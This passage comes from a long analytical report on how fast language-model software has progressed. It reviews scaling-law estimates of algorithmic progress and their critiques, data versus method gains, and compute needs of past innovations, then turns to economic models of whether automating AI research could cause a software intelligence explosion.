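Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and found enough information to use 231. For each they had the publication date, the number of weights $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the loss on a standard collection of text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. They then fitted a scaling law in which weights and data become more useful with time:

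$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{g_N t}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{g_D t}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $t$ is the number of years since a starting date. The rates $g_N$ and $g_D$ measure how much better researchers get each year at using weights and text, respectively. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two rates add up to the rate of software progress, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every $\ln 2/(g_N + g_D)$ years.

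Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula. Their preferred one gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling the estimates from different versions gave 7.5 months, with a range from 1.7 to 22.5. A halving time of 7.5 months means that the compute needed falls about threefold each year. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 the total gain is

$$2^{108/7.5} \approx 22{,}000$$

This famous number is an extrapolation, and a small change in the halving time changes it greatly. A halving time of 6.1 months would give about 210,000, and the 8.4 months in the first version of the paper would give about 7,400. No comparison in the data showed a gain as large as 10,000. Over the same period, the compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the performance improvement to this scaling.

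The published version of the paper also raised the transformer's gain from 7.2 to 9.6, with a range from 4.3 to 34.5. Because gains multiply, the transformer's share of all software progress is a ratio of logarithms:

$$\frac{\log 9.6}{\log 20{,}000} \approx 0.23$$

By this measure, the transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress, and everything else contributed more than three quarters of the total. But the same calculation with Gundlach and colleagues' experimental figures, 352 out of 3,360, puts the transformer's share at 72 per cent.

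Much of the disagreement comes from the formula, which assumes that methods improve steadily over time and so counts the transformer's growing advantage as new progress each year. Ho and colleagues also tested versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the data almost as well. The data are therefore consistent with either many small inventions or one large invention whose benefit increased with scale.

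The team also let the rate of progress differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, but other dividing years made little difference. In MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, the team favors the reading that software progress kept a roughly constant pace while growth in compute accelerated.

A constant pace would count against the idea that faster experiments bring faster discoveries, because researchers had far more compute in 2023 than in 2014. But the test was too weak to detect a moderate acceleration, and discoveries may have become harder to make. When Ho and colleagues used only models without the transformer architecture, the range for the halving time was -11.7 to 8.0 months, where a negative value would mean that methods were getting worse. The published record therefore cannot show how fast the field would have advanced without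 the transformer.

### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the formula treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good methods. But some have better methods than others, and laboratories decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests.

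If laboratories with better methods also train on more text, their models do well for both reasons. The data include only the amount of text, so the fit overestimates the effect of text and underestimates the progress of methods. The bias is reversed if laboratories with better methods train on less text because they need less to beat their rivals. Whitfill does not know which is more common.

One clue is the exponent $\beta$, which measures how much more text helps. Experiments that hold the method fixed put it at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has $\beta$ in the denominator, so a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. At a ninth of the rate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to

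$$22{,}000^{1/9} \approx 3$$

over the whole nine years. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues put the gap down to the scale of the models in their data. The correction is probably too large. Even in tiny models, the LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer, so a total gain of three is hard to believe.

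Whitfill also simulated data with a known rate of progress, 45 per cent per year, using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study. The standard analysis gave only 16.5 per cent when the correlation between better methods and more text was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was minus 0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume, but the example shows that a precise-looking estimate can be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. He proposes experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the method themselves, and he and Ho argued for them in a newsletter for Epoch AI in November 2025.

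### Ho's second look

Ho returned to the subject in 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for Epoch AI that openly discusses the weaknesses of his own work. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate covers the training behind reasoning models, which the original study left out. He adds that his guess might change from one day to the next.

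The published estimates he reviewed for pretraining have central values between about 3 and 20 times per year, and their error ranges together span 1.1 to 300. All rely on observations of released models, but companies often do not publish their training compute, and tests become too easy before they can be used to measure a long trend. Some researchers choose a level of performance and plot the compute used by the models that reached it. With only a few models on the plot, this method can give absurd estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Continued for a year, that rate would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times.

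*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that even the better data leave much uncertainty. It estimates a gain of 5 times per year for Meta's LLaMA models, with a range from 2 to 10, and a gain of 4 times per year for the LLaMA 2 family, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 10. The researchers had too little data to tell whether gains were larger at higher levels of compute.

Ho still thinks severalfold progress per year is likely, because different approaches and individual cases both point to it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with about the same compute, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times per year. But a bias like the one Whitfill described could affect all of the approaches, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

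He also questions how to interpret the numbers. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if methods became ten times more efficient each year, the later model's would be about a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers, and the differences between them look far too small to account for such a large gain. Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations: the gains that grow with scale, and better data.

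### Better data or better methods

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most "algorithmic progress" is really data progress. Early models trained on raw web pages, while current models train on carefully filtered text and on examples that experts or other models write for the tasks developers care about. Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture. Companies that supply training data to AI labs now earn about a billion dollars a year each, which suggests the labs find the data valuable.

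Some gains from data can look like gains from better methods. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability without creating a new one.

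However, better data cannot explain all of the progress. The best-known estimate, 22,000-fold, is based on loss on fixed collections of text, which better training data improves much less than it improves scores on mathematics tests, for example. Millidge's argument therefore applies better to the progress that users notice than to this estimate.

In September 2026, researchers measured the effects of better training recipes and better text separately. They took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while updating the recipe over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7. These figures apply to models trained with $10^{19}$ operations and graded on ten fairly easy tests. The earliest text was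 web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was a far larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness.

The researchers concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. If the savings in compute were independent too, they would multiply to about 44-fold. But the measured joint improvement of 1.57 times per year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years, so some of the savings overlap.

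They also warned that the result does not prove that work on methods hardly mattered. Many improvements in method keep larger training runs from breaking down, a benefit that does not appear in small runs. Careful filtering may matter less to a large model, which can also learn from mediocre text. The experiment covered only pretraining, although many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. The 2019 recipe already used a transformer, so the comparison also leaves out the largest change in architecture.

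If better data drove much of recent progress, that partly supports and partly weakens the claim that AGI requires a paradigm shift. Fast experiments work well for choosing training text, because researchers can train a small model on each candidate collection and compare the results. AI systems could do much of this work. But curating the web has limits, and Millidge thinks the need to pay experts to cover one skill after another is a sign that language models still lack an essential ability to learn.

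### How much compute past innovations used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the most direct statistical test of proposition 2. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, asked whether limits on compute would slow the invention of better methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models. For each, he added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments, including tests of altered versions, and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave it.

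| Innovation | Year | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0\times10^{19}$ |
| Simplified normalisation | 2019 | $1.4\times10^{20}$ |
| SwiGLU units | 2020 | $5.6\times10^{20}$ |
| Rotary marking of word positions | 2021 | $9.6\times10^{19}$ |
| Hoffmann's scaling rule | 2022 | $1.1\times10^{23}$ |
| Attention heads that share keys and values | 2023 | $1.9\times10^{21}$ |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | $1.2\times10^{23}$ |
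| DeepSeek's compressed attention memory | 2024 | $1.6\times10^{23}$ |

The transformer used $4\times10^{19}$ operations, the least compute of the eight architectural innovations on Barnett's list. Eight Nvidia H100 chips, a small machine by current standards, could do that many in under an hour and a half at full speed. DeepSeek's compressed attention memory, a much smaller change, used almost 4,000 times as much compute. An idea's importance is evidently a poor predictor of how much compute the experiments behind it use.

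Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation. Most of these are ways to spread training over many chips without changing the result, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model. But several required a lot of hardware for a short time.

Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under a strict compute limit. Capping either total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 or hardware at eight H100s would have ruled out about half. He concluded that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow progress dramatically, partly because researchers would adapt by running smaller tests and stopping bad ones earlier.

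However, the computation required is rising quickly. Among innovations that used a significant amount, the total grew by a factor of 2.5 per year (range 1.9 to 3.4). The compute that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 per year, so researchers were spending more money as well as using better chips. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take $10^{24}$ operations. It is unclear whether researchers need that much or simply use what they have.

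These results support proposition 2 for the transformer, but they have important gaps. Barnett counted only the experiments that successful papers reported. Most of Parmar's transformer variants, for instance, are missing, as are the failures of every team that tried something else. He also left out the earlier research that each innovation built on, later tests at larger scale, the unpublished methods of closed laboratories, and all the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Barnett notes that the totals are therefore lower bounds on what researchers used, though a more efficient researcher might have needed less.

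Another limitation is that the count treats all innovations as equal, when half of them might account for most of the benefit or very little of it. And even if each discovery took little compute, more compute might still have helped. A single small experiment may be enough to make a discovery, but a lab that can run a thousand at once will usually make it sooner.

### Byrnes's account and the price of GPT-2

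Steve Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that a few jumps produced most of the progress. He says he has no experience training language models, so he relies mainly on Gundlach and colleagues. He thinks the transformer made a huge difference and the corrected scaling rule fixed one serious mistake. He estimates that everything else in the core learning method since 2018 adds up to perhaps a factor of ten, or about 30 per cent per year. He roughly attributes a threefold gain to mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold to the small refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and twofold to tricks they did not test.

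He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories, including better data, methods for handling long texts, and more efficient use of chips. Gains in chip efficiency are limited because nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity. In figures collected by a critic of his essay, large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30 and 55 per cent, with no great improvement. Engineers spent much of their effort in those years keeping ever larger groups of chips busy.

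Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat cost about $73. Byrnes divides the roughly 600-fold saving as follows:

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600$$

The four factors account for cheaper hardware, better learning methods, more efficient use of the hardware, and better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is a factor of 100 in seven years, slightly less than a doubling every year. This is a useful real example, and the rate is well below Ho's best guess, although a model as small as GPT-2 would not show gains that appear only at scale. The division into four factors is much weaker evidence, because Byrnes chose numbers to fit his account and the known total.

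In a passage Byrnes quotes, however, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. He guesses that together they now give a fourfold gain per year. Byrnes replies that this would mean a 16,000-fold gain in seven years, which he finds incredible, and suspects that Amodei counts some hardware progress twice. But Amodei may have meant that progress was slower in the past. He also knows unpublished methods that Byrnes does not, though as the head of an AI company he has reasons to present progress as fast.

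Other readers objected that DeepSeek and its rivals use dozens of improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. One reader credited Muon, a new training procedure, with a twofold gain on its own. Byrnes raised his estimate partly in response to such comments. A co-author of the experimental study added that it deliberately covered only the years up to early 2023. The case for a few large jumps is therefore fairly good up to that date and much less certain afterwards.

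### Continuous progress and the next shift

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued that AI will advance continuously. In this debate, continuous progress can still be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes him describing AI as another, faster step in a pattern of accelerating growth, without a sudden break from the trend.

Christiano also suggested in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017 and a large budget, could plausibly have come close to the best machine learning of 2017 within three years. If he is right, progress was limited mainly by hardware, software and data, and ideas came quickly once researchers had them. This fits the long delay before AlexNet, but it seems optimistic about later inventions, since the step from Bahdanau's attention to the transformer alone took the whole field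 about three years.

Byrnes agrees that researchers soon get close to the best a given method can do, but he makes an exception for paradigm shifts, which may be hard to find. This exception is the main point at issue for AGI. If he is right, progress could be rapid after each shift, and the next shift could still take a long time to arrive.

Those who expect jumps observe that the best technology of one period often does not descend from the best of the period before, as when cars replaced horses. On this view, AGI will come from research that most people now ignore, not from improving language models. Defenders of continuity answer that new technology usually starts out poor. The cars of 1910 were only slightly better than horses for long journeys, and early refrigerators could contaminate the ice with ammonia. People switched when the new machine became marginally better, so performance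 rose smoothly even though the design changed completely. The transformer fits this pattern too, since its early versions only matched the LSTM.

The two sides therefore make different predictions about the next shift. One forecast from the continuity side is that a moderately different architecture will appear in 2027, overtake the transformer in 2029 and then speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. That would be similar to what happened when the transformer arrived and the trend in language modelling steepened by less than a factor of two. A discovery that allowed AI to take over the world within a year would require a roughly eightfold change, which has no precedent in the record.

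If progress is continuous, a successor paradigm should be visible for some years as a promising but inferior alternative, and how fast it catches up will depend largely on compute and engineering. Otherwise, it may arrive without warning. The statistics include essentially one shift of this size, and although it supports continuity, a single example is little basis for a general rule.

### Abilities that compute ratios leave out

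Compute-equivalent gains are defined only for methods that can reach the same result. An LSTM and a transformer can both predict a Wikipedia article, so we can measure how much more compute the LSTM needs to do it equally well. If a method can't achieve some ability at any scale, no ratio exists, and the data leave that ability out. Loss on ordinary text also misses much of what people value in a model. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made models far better at mathematics and programming, but that improvement barely shows up in a study of how well they predict Wikipedia.

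Some of these changes can still be expressed as ratios. Epoch AI puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests, because matching their scores without the extra training would have required a much larger model. This assumes that a large enough model would eventually have reached those scores. Whether language models can reach AGI by growing is the point in dispute in proposition 1, so a method that assumes they can improve without limit cannot settle it. The record can show how much past progress came from a shift like the transformer, but it cannot show whether AGI requires another such shift.

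## Economic models of research: ideas, compute and waiting time

If AI systems did most AI research, thinking and programming would become abundant while chips stayed scarce. Economists have tried to calculate how much faster the field would then advance, using models first built for factories and whole economies. With defensible inputs, the results range from a modest speed-up to runaway growth. The models also have no separate term for a rare discovery like the transformer, so they alone can't show whether the need for such discoveries is holding back AGI.

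### Labour, compute and a ceiling

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. For AI research it is

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is the compute available for experiments, and $L$ is research labour, whether human or machine. All three equal 1 today. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is how important compute is today.

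The parameter $\rho$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is 1, labour replaces compute at a constant rate, and enough researchers could do the research without any compute. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, and each doubling of labour raises the pace by the same proportion. If $\rho$ is negative, the inputs are complements, like lorries and drivers, and a shortage of one limits the use of the other.

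Suppose compute stays at 1, the weights are equal and labour grows without limit. When $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

$$Y_{\max} = 0.5^{1/\rho}, \qquad \text{so for } \rho = -0.2: \quad 0.5^{-5} = 32$$

Unlimited researchers would then make software progress at most 32 times as fast. The formula gives these speed-ups for other values:

| $\rho$ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
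|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The choice of $\rho$ matters fairly little for the first tenfold increase in labour but a great deal after the first thousandfold. Tom Davidson of Forethought reports in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that estimates of $\rho$ from elsewhere in the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited a study of US manufacturing, with $\rho$ at about −0.4, to argue that a software-driven acceleration would soon run short of compute.

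Davidson doubts that these factory figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, while automation could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers better or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best instead of the average. A factory may also need years to reorganise around a larger workforce, while AI systems might reorganise in days. He puts $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0. His reasons for distrusting the factory figures are good, but they don't include a measurement to replace those figures.

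A commenter on Davidson's piece pointed out that if compute limits the value of labour in this formula, labour limits the value of compute in the same way. The commenter estimated that compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, while labour at the frontier grew at most 10,000-fold. If $\rho$ were −0.4 and the two inputs had been in balance in 2012, much of that extra compute would have added almost nothing, which is hard to believe.

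The weights matter as much as $\rho$ does. With $\rho$ still at −0.2, the ceiling is 243 if compute's weight is one third, 32 if it is one half, and 7.6 if it is two thirds. Nobody knows the weight well enough to say which of these ceilings is right.

### Returns to research

A software intelligence explosion would be AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, argues that this is plausible once AI can do all of AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

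In the report's example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings require only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and 1.125 months, and progress accelerates. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so something outside the example would have to stop the process.

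The quantity that separates the two cases is the return to research, $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers share the work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

At $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same amount of time. At $r = 0.7$, each takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, and at $r = 1.4$, each takes 18 per cent less time.

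Forethought relies on estimates by Epoch AI, which compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (an optimisation method) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite later central estimates of $r$, from 1.2 to 1.9, for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Davidson and Eth, so the paper is not independent support for Forethought's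 case.

These estimates have two main weaknesses. The statistical studies showed that the rate of software progress is uncertain by a factor of several. The number of researchers is also a poor measure of research effort, because the compute available to each of them was growing too. If that growth in compute caused some of the progress, a calculation based on headcount credits it to the researchers and makes $r$ too high.

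### What fixed compute does to the explosion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES formula and the return to research into one model. With fixed compute, the condition for an explosion depends on $\rho$:

- If $\rho$ is above 0, the return must exceed 1, as in Forethought's example.
- If $\rho$ is 0, labour counts only with its weight in the formula, so $r(1-\alpha)$ must exceed 1.
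- If $\rho$ is below 0, extra labour eventually stops helping, and an explosion requires that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

With equal weights, the middle condition would require $r$ to exceed 2, but all three central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are lower.

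Davidson replies that researchers need experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, and the full value of $r$ applies. A sceptic can reply that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, and better software does not increase how many of those a laboratory can run. Davidson again answers that software progress has not slowed as such runs became rarer.

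His observation would be stronger if software progress did not depend on the size of training runs. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, most of the measured gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. Software progress may therefore have stayed fast partly because training runs kept growing, which they would not do in a software-only explosion.

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they estimated how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee. They expressed the result as $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, where a value above 1 means there is no ceiling.

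The first version, which counted total research compute, gave 2.58, meaning that researchers and compute substitute easily for each other. The second counted only experiments close to the size of the largest runs and gave −0.10, an impossible value that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

The second estimate deserves particular caution because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for each company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this made the number of large experiments a company could run constant. The true ratio may be very different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024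 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. The error would matter only if the true ratio varied between companies or over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask, without choosing a value of $\rho$, whether AI progress would already keep accelerating if outside inputs such as human labour and training compute stopped growing. For that to happen, the product of three responses must exceed 1: how much software improves when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software improves.

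For the first, they assume that research inputs and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, which gives a value of 1. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, and get about 6.5. The condition is then

$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \text{so } x > 0.15$$

where $x$ is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

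The best available estimate falls short. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little proven benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and spreading that over 16 points gives

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research about twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that AI has not reached the threshold and is probably approaching it.

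Assuming faster past progress would reverse the result. If software efficiency grows tenfold each year, as Ho guessed in 2026, and research inputs still triple, the first value becomes $\ln 10/\ln 3 \approx 2.1$ and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point. But inputs may also be growing faster now, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

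Even if AI research crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI learns to improve only one. Making that step a thousand times cheaper would cut the total cost by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as reducing the computation a model needs to run, and less with new architectures.

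They say that agents which raise benchmark scores might remain poor at finding major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. But they allow that a narrow system might find such a method while trying to raise a score, because better learning usually improves the score.

An appendix raises another difficulty, with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

for capability $C$, algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until someone buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past methods may favour large scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing, and that a laboratory with fixed compute might find methods that suit small runs. In their view, researchers who lack compute have little reason to look for methods that need more of it, and no way to test them. The neural network researchers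 of 1986 to 2012 are at least a partial exception, since many of them pursued a method whose main benefits they could not yet afford to demonstrate.

### Lambert's practical brakes

Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the open language model Tülu 3, objects that research does not look much like these equations. In his 2025 Interconnects article *State of play of AI progress*, he responds to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which automation makes AI research at least a hundred times as fast. He argues that such a gain would be possible only if writing code and using chips efficiently were the whole problem.

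In his experience, researchers spend much of their time looking through data, building intuitions and starting ambitious runs on a hunch. While developing Tülu 3, for example, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising a score. Models have also become harder to improve as they have gained search, memory and other tools, because changing one part of a larger system makes less difference to the whole. He doubts that the leading laboratories would give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of compute, because it is so scarce there.

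OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding computation has weakened this last point, although coding tools that people supervise are still some way from AI researchers with their own budgets. Lambert's observation about ideas has held up better. He expects AI systems to use rapid trial and error to improve narrow measures such as loss. He says this makes a model somewhat better, but it is not what led people to attempt GPT-3 or to scale up the reinforcement learning behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If he is right, automation will speed up the lower rungs of the ladder of changes much more than the upper ones.

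### Adding a rare discovery

The economic models cannot represent Lambert's distinction because they treat progress as a single continuous quantity. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* counts every source of progress other than extra compute as "software". Chan and colleagues list new paradigms alongside better training data and better research management. A forecast of a thousandfold gain in software could therefore mean either a version of today's language models that needs a thousandth of the compute or a new kind of learning system.

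Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, comes closer to making the distinction. He credits perhaps 99 per cent of past gains to improvements that need a lot of compute. He concludes that the speed of an AI takeoff depends on how rare and hard to find such advances are, but he does not put this into an equation.

A simple one can show what is at stake. It is an illustration and does not estimate anything. Suppose nine years pass between paradigm shifts, and researchers spend a share $e$ of that time waiting on experiments. If experiments become ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the interval becomes

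$$9\left(\frac{e}{10} + 1 - e\right) = 9(1 - 0.9e) \text{ years}$$

| Share of time spent waiting on experiments | Interval with experiments ten times as fast | Interval with instant experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $e = 0.1$ | 8.2 years | 8.1 years |
| $e = 0.5$ | 5.0 years | 4.5 years |
| $e = 0.9$ | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work that people share with AI, with the novelty of a task in place of the part that cannot be sped up.

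Proposition 2, that faster experiments do not bring paradigm shifts sooner, amounts to claiming that $e$ is close to zero. Someone who expects faster experiments to bring the next shift quickly must assume that $e$ is near 0.9. Faster chips would not settle the dispute, because at $e = 0.1$ even instant experiments save less than a year.

The histories give a rough estimate of $e$. If the transformer's inventors spent two months of a three-year path waiting for training runs, $e$ was about 0.06 for them. It was probably higher for the field as a whole, because most of the transformer's parts came from other groups' experiments.

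AlexNet is different, because researchers were waiting for computers to become fast enough, not for a queue of runs to finish. If computer speed doubles every two years, a tenfold head start in 1986 would have been worth 3.3 doublings and saved only 6.6 of the 26 years, even though compute was the main obstacle. The illustration gives the same proportional saving when $e$ is about 0.28. A ten-thousandfold head start would have saved all 26 years.

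Two cases are a very small sample, and both figures depend on what counts as waiting. The nine years are the transformer's age in 2026, not an interval between two shifts that everyone recognises. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as a shift, the last interval was seven years.

### Can more researchers shorten the rest?

The illustration so far assumes that the time not spent waiting on experiments stays the same. But AI might also shorten the time people spend thinking, programming and persuading colleagues. If it speeds up that part by a factor of $q$, the interval becomes

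$$9\left(\frac{e}{10} + \frac{1-e}{q}\right) \text{ years}$$

With $e$ at 0.1 and $q$ at 3, this gives 2.8 years instead of 8.2. The next paradigm shift could therefore come soon even if Proposition 2 is true. Forecasting a long wait also requires assuming that AI cannot help much with the thinking.

How much extra researchers would help depends on the kind of search. Suppose the next paradigm is one of many unrelated ideas, and a research group has a one-in-nine chance of finding it in any year. One group would wait nine years on average, while nine groups working on different ideas would wait about one. Now suppose the discovery takes three insights, each of which depends on the one before and takes three years to work out. Nine groups would then wait nine years, as long as one group would.

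In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the usual models wrongly assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. The models do allow each extra researcher to contribute less than the last, but they set no limit on speed. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

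In AI research, he identifies two such limits. The first is the length of a training run, since some of its calculations must wait for earlier ones. The second is coordination, since researchers must divide the work, avoid repeating it and combine their results. Better coordination tools, such as software that manages teams of AI agents, raise the number who can usefully work at once. An explosion can run at full speed only if these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve slowly enough, growth may rise to a faster rate but not keep accelerating.

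Copies of one AI model can share code and records and don't need years of education, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain from replacing human research teams with AI. But copies also share their biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though AI teams are much less varied at present.

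The history of machine learning includes both kinds of search. More researchers in the 1970s would mostly have discovered backpropagation yet again. A hundred more groups in 2014 might have reached each step from Bahdanau's attention to the transformer sooner, but they could hardly have skipped any.

Recent hiring weakly supports the same view. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold each year from 2023 to 2025. That growth did not produce an agreed successor to the transformer, but most of the new staff were probably hired to build products and improve existing models.

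Speed of thought matters more than the number of researchers when insights depend on one another. Ten human researchers cannot complete a chain of reasoning ten times as fast as one, but an AI system that thinks ten times as fast could, if it can take every step and no step has to wait for a training run. If none of the system's copies can produce the decisive insight, $q$ stays close to 1 regardless of their number or speed.

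Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. That would show when extra agents start to repeat one another's work. It would reveal less about the search for a new paradigm, because somebody has already chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers.

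## AI systems that do AI research

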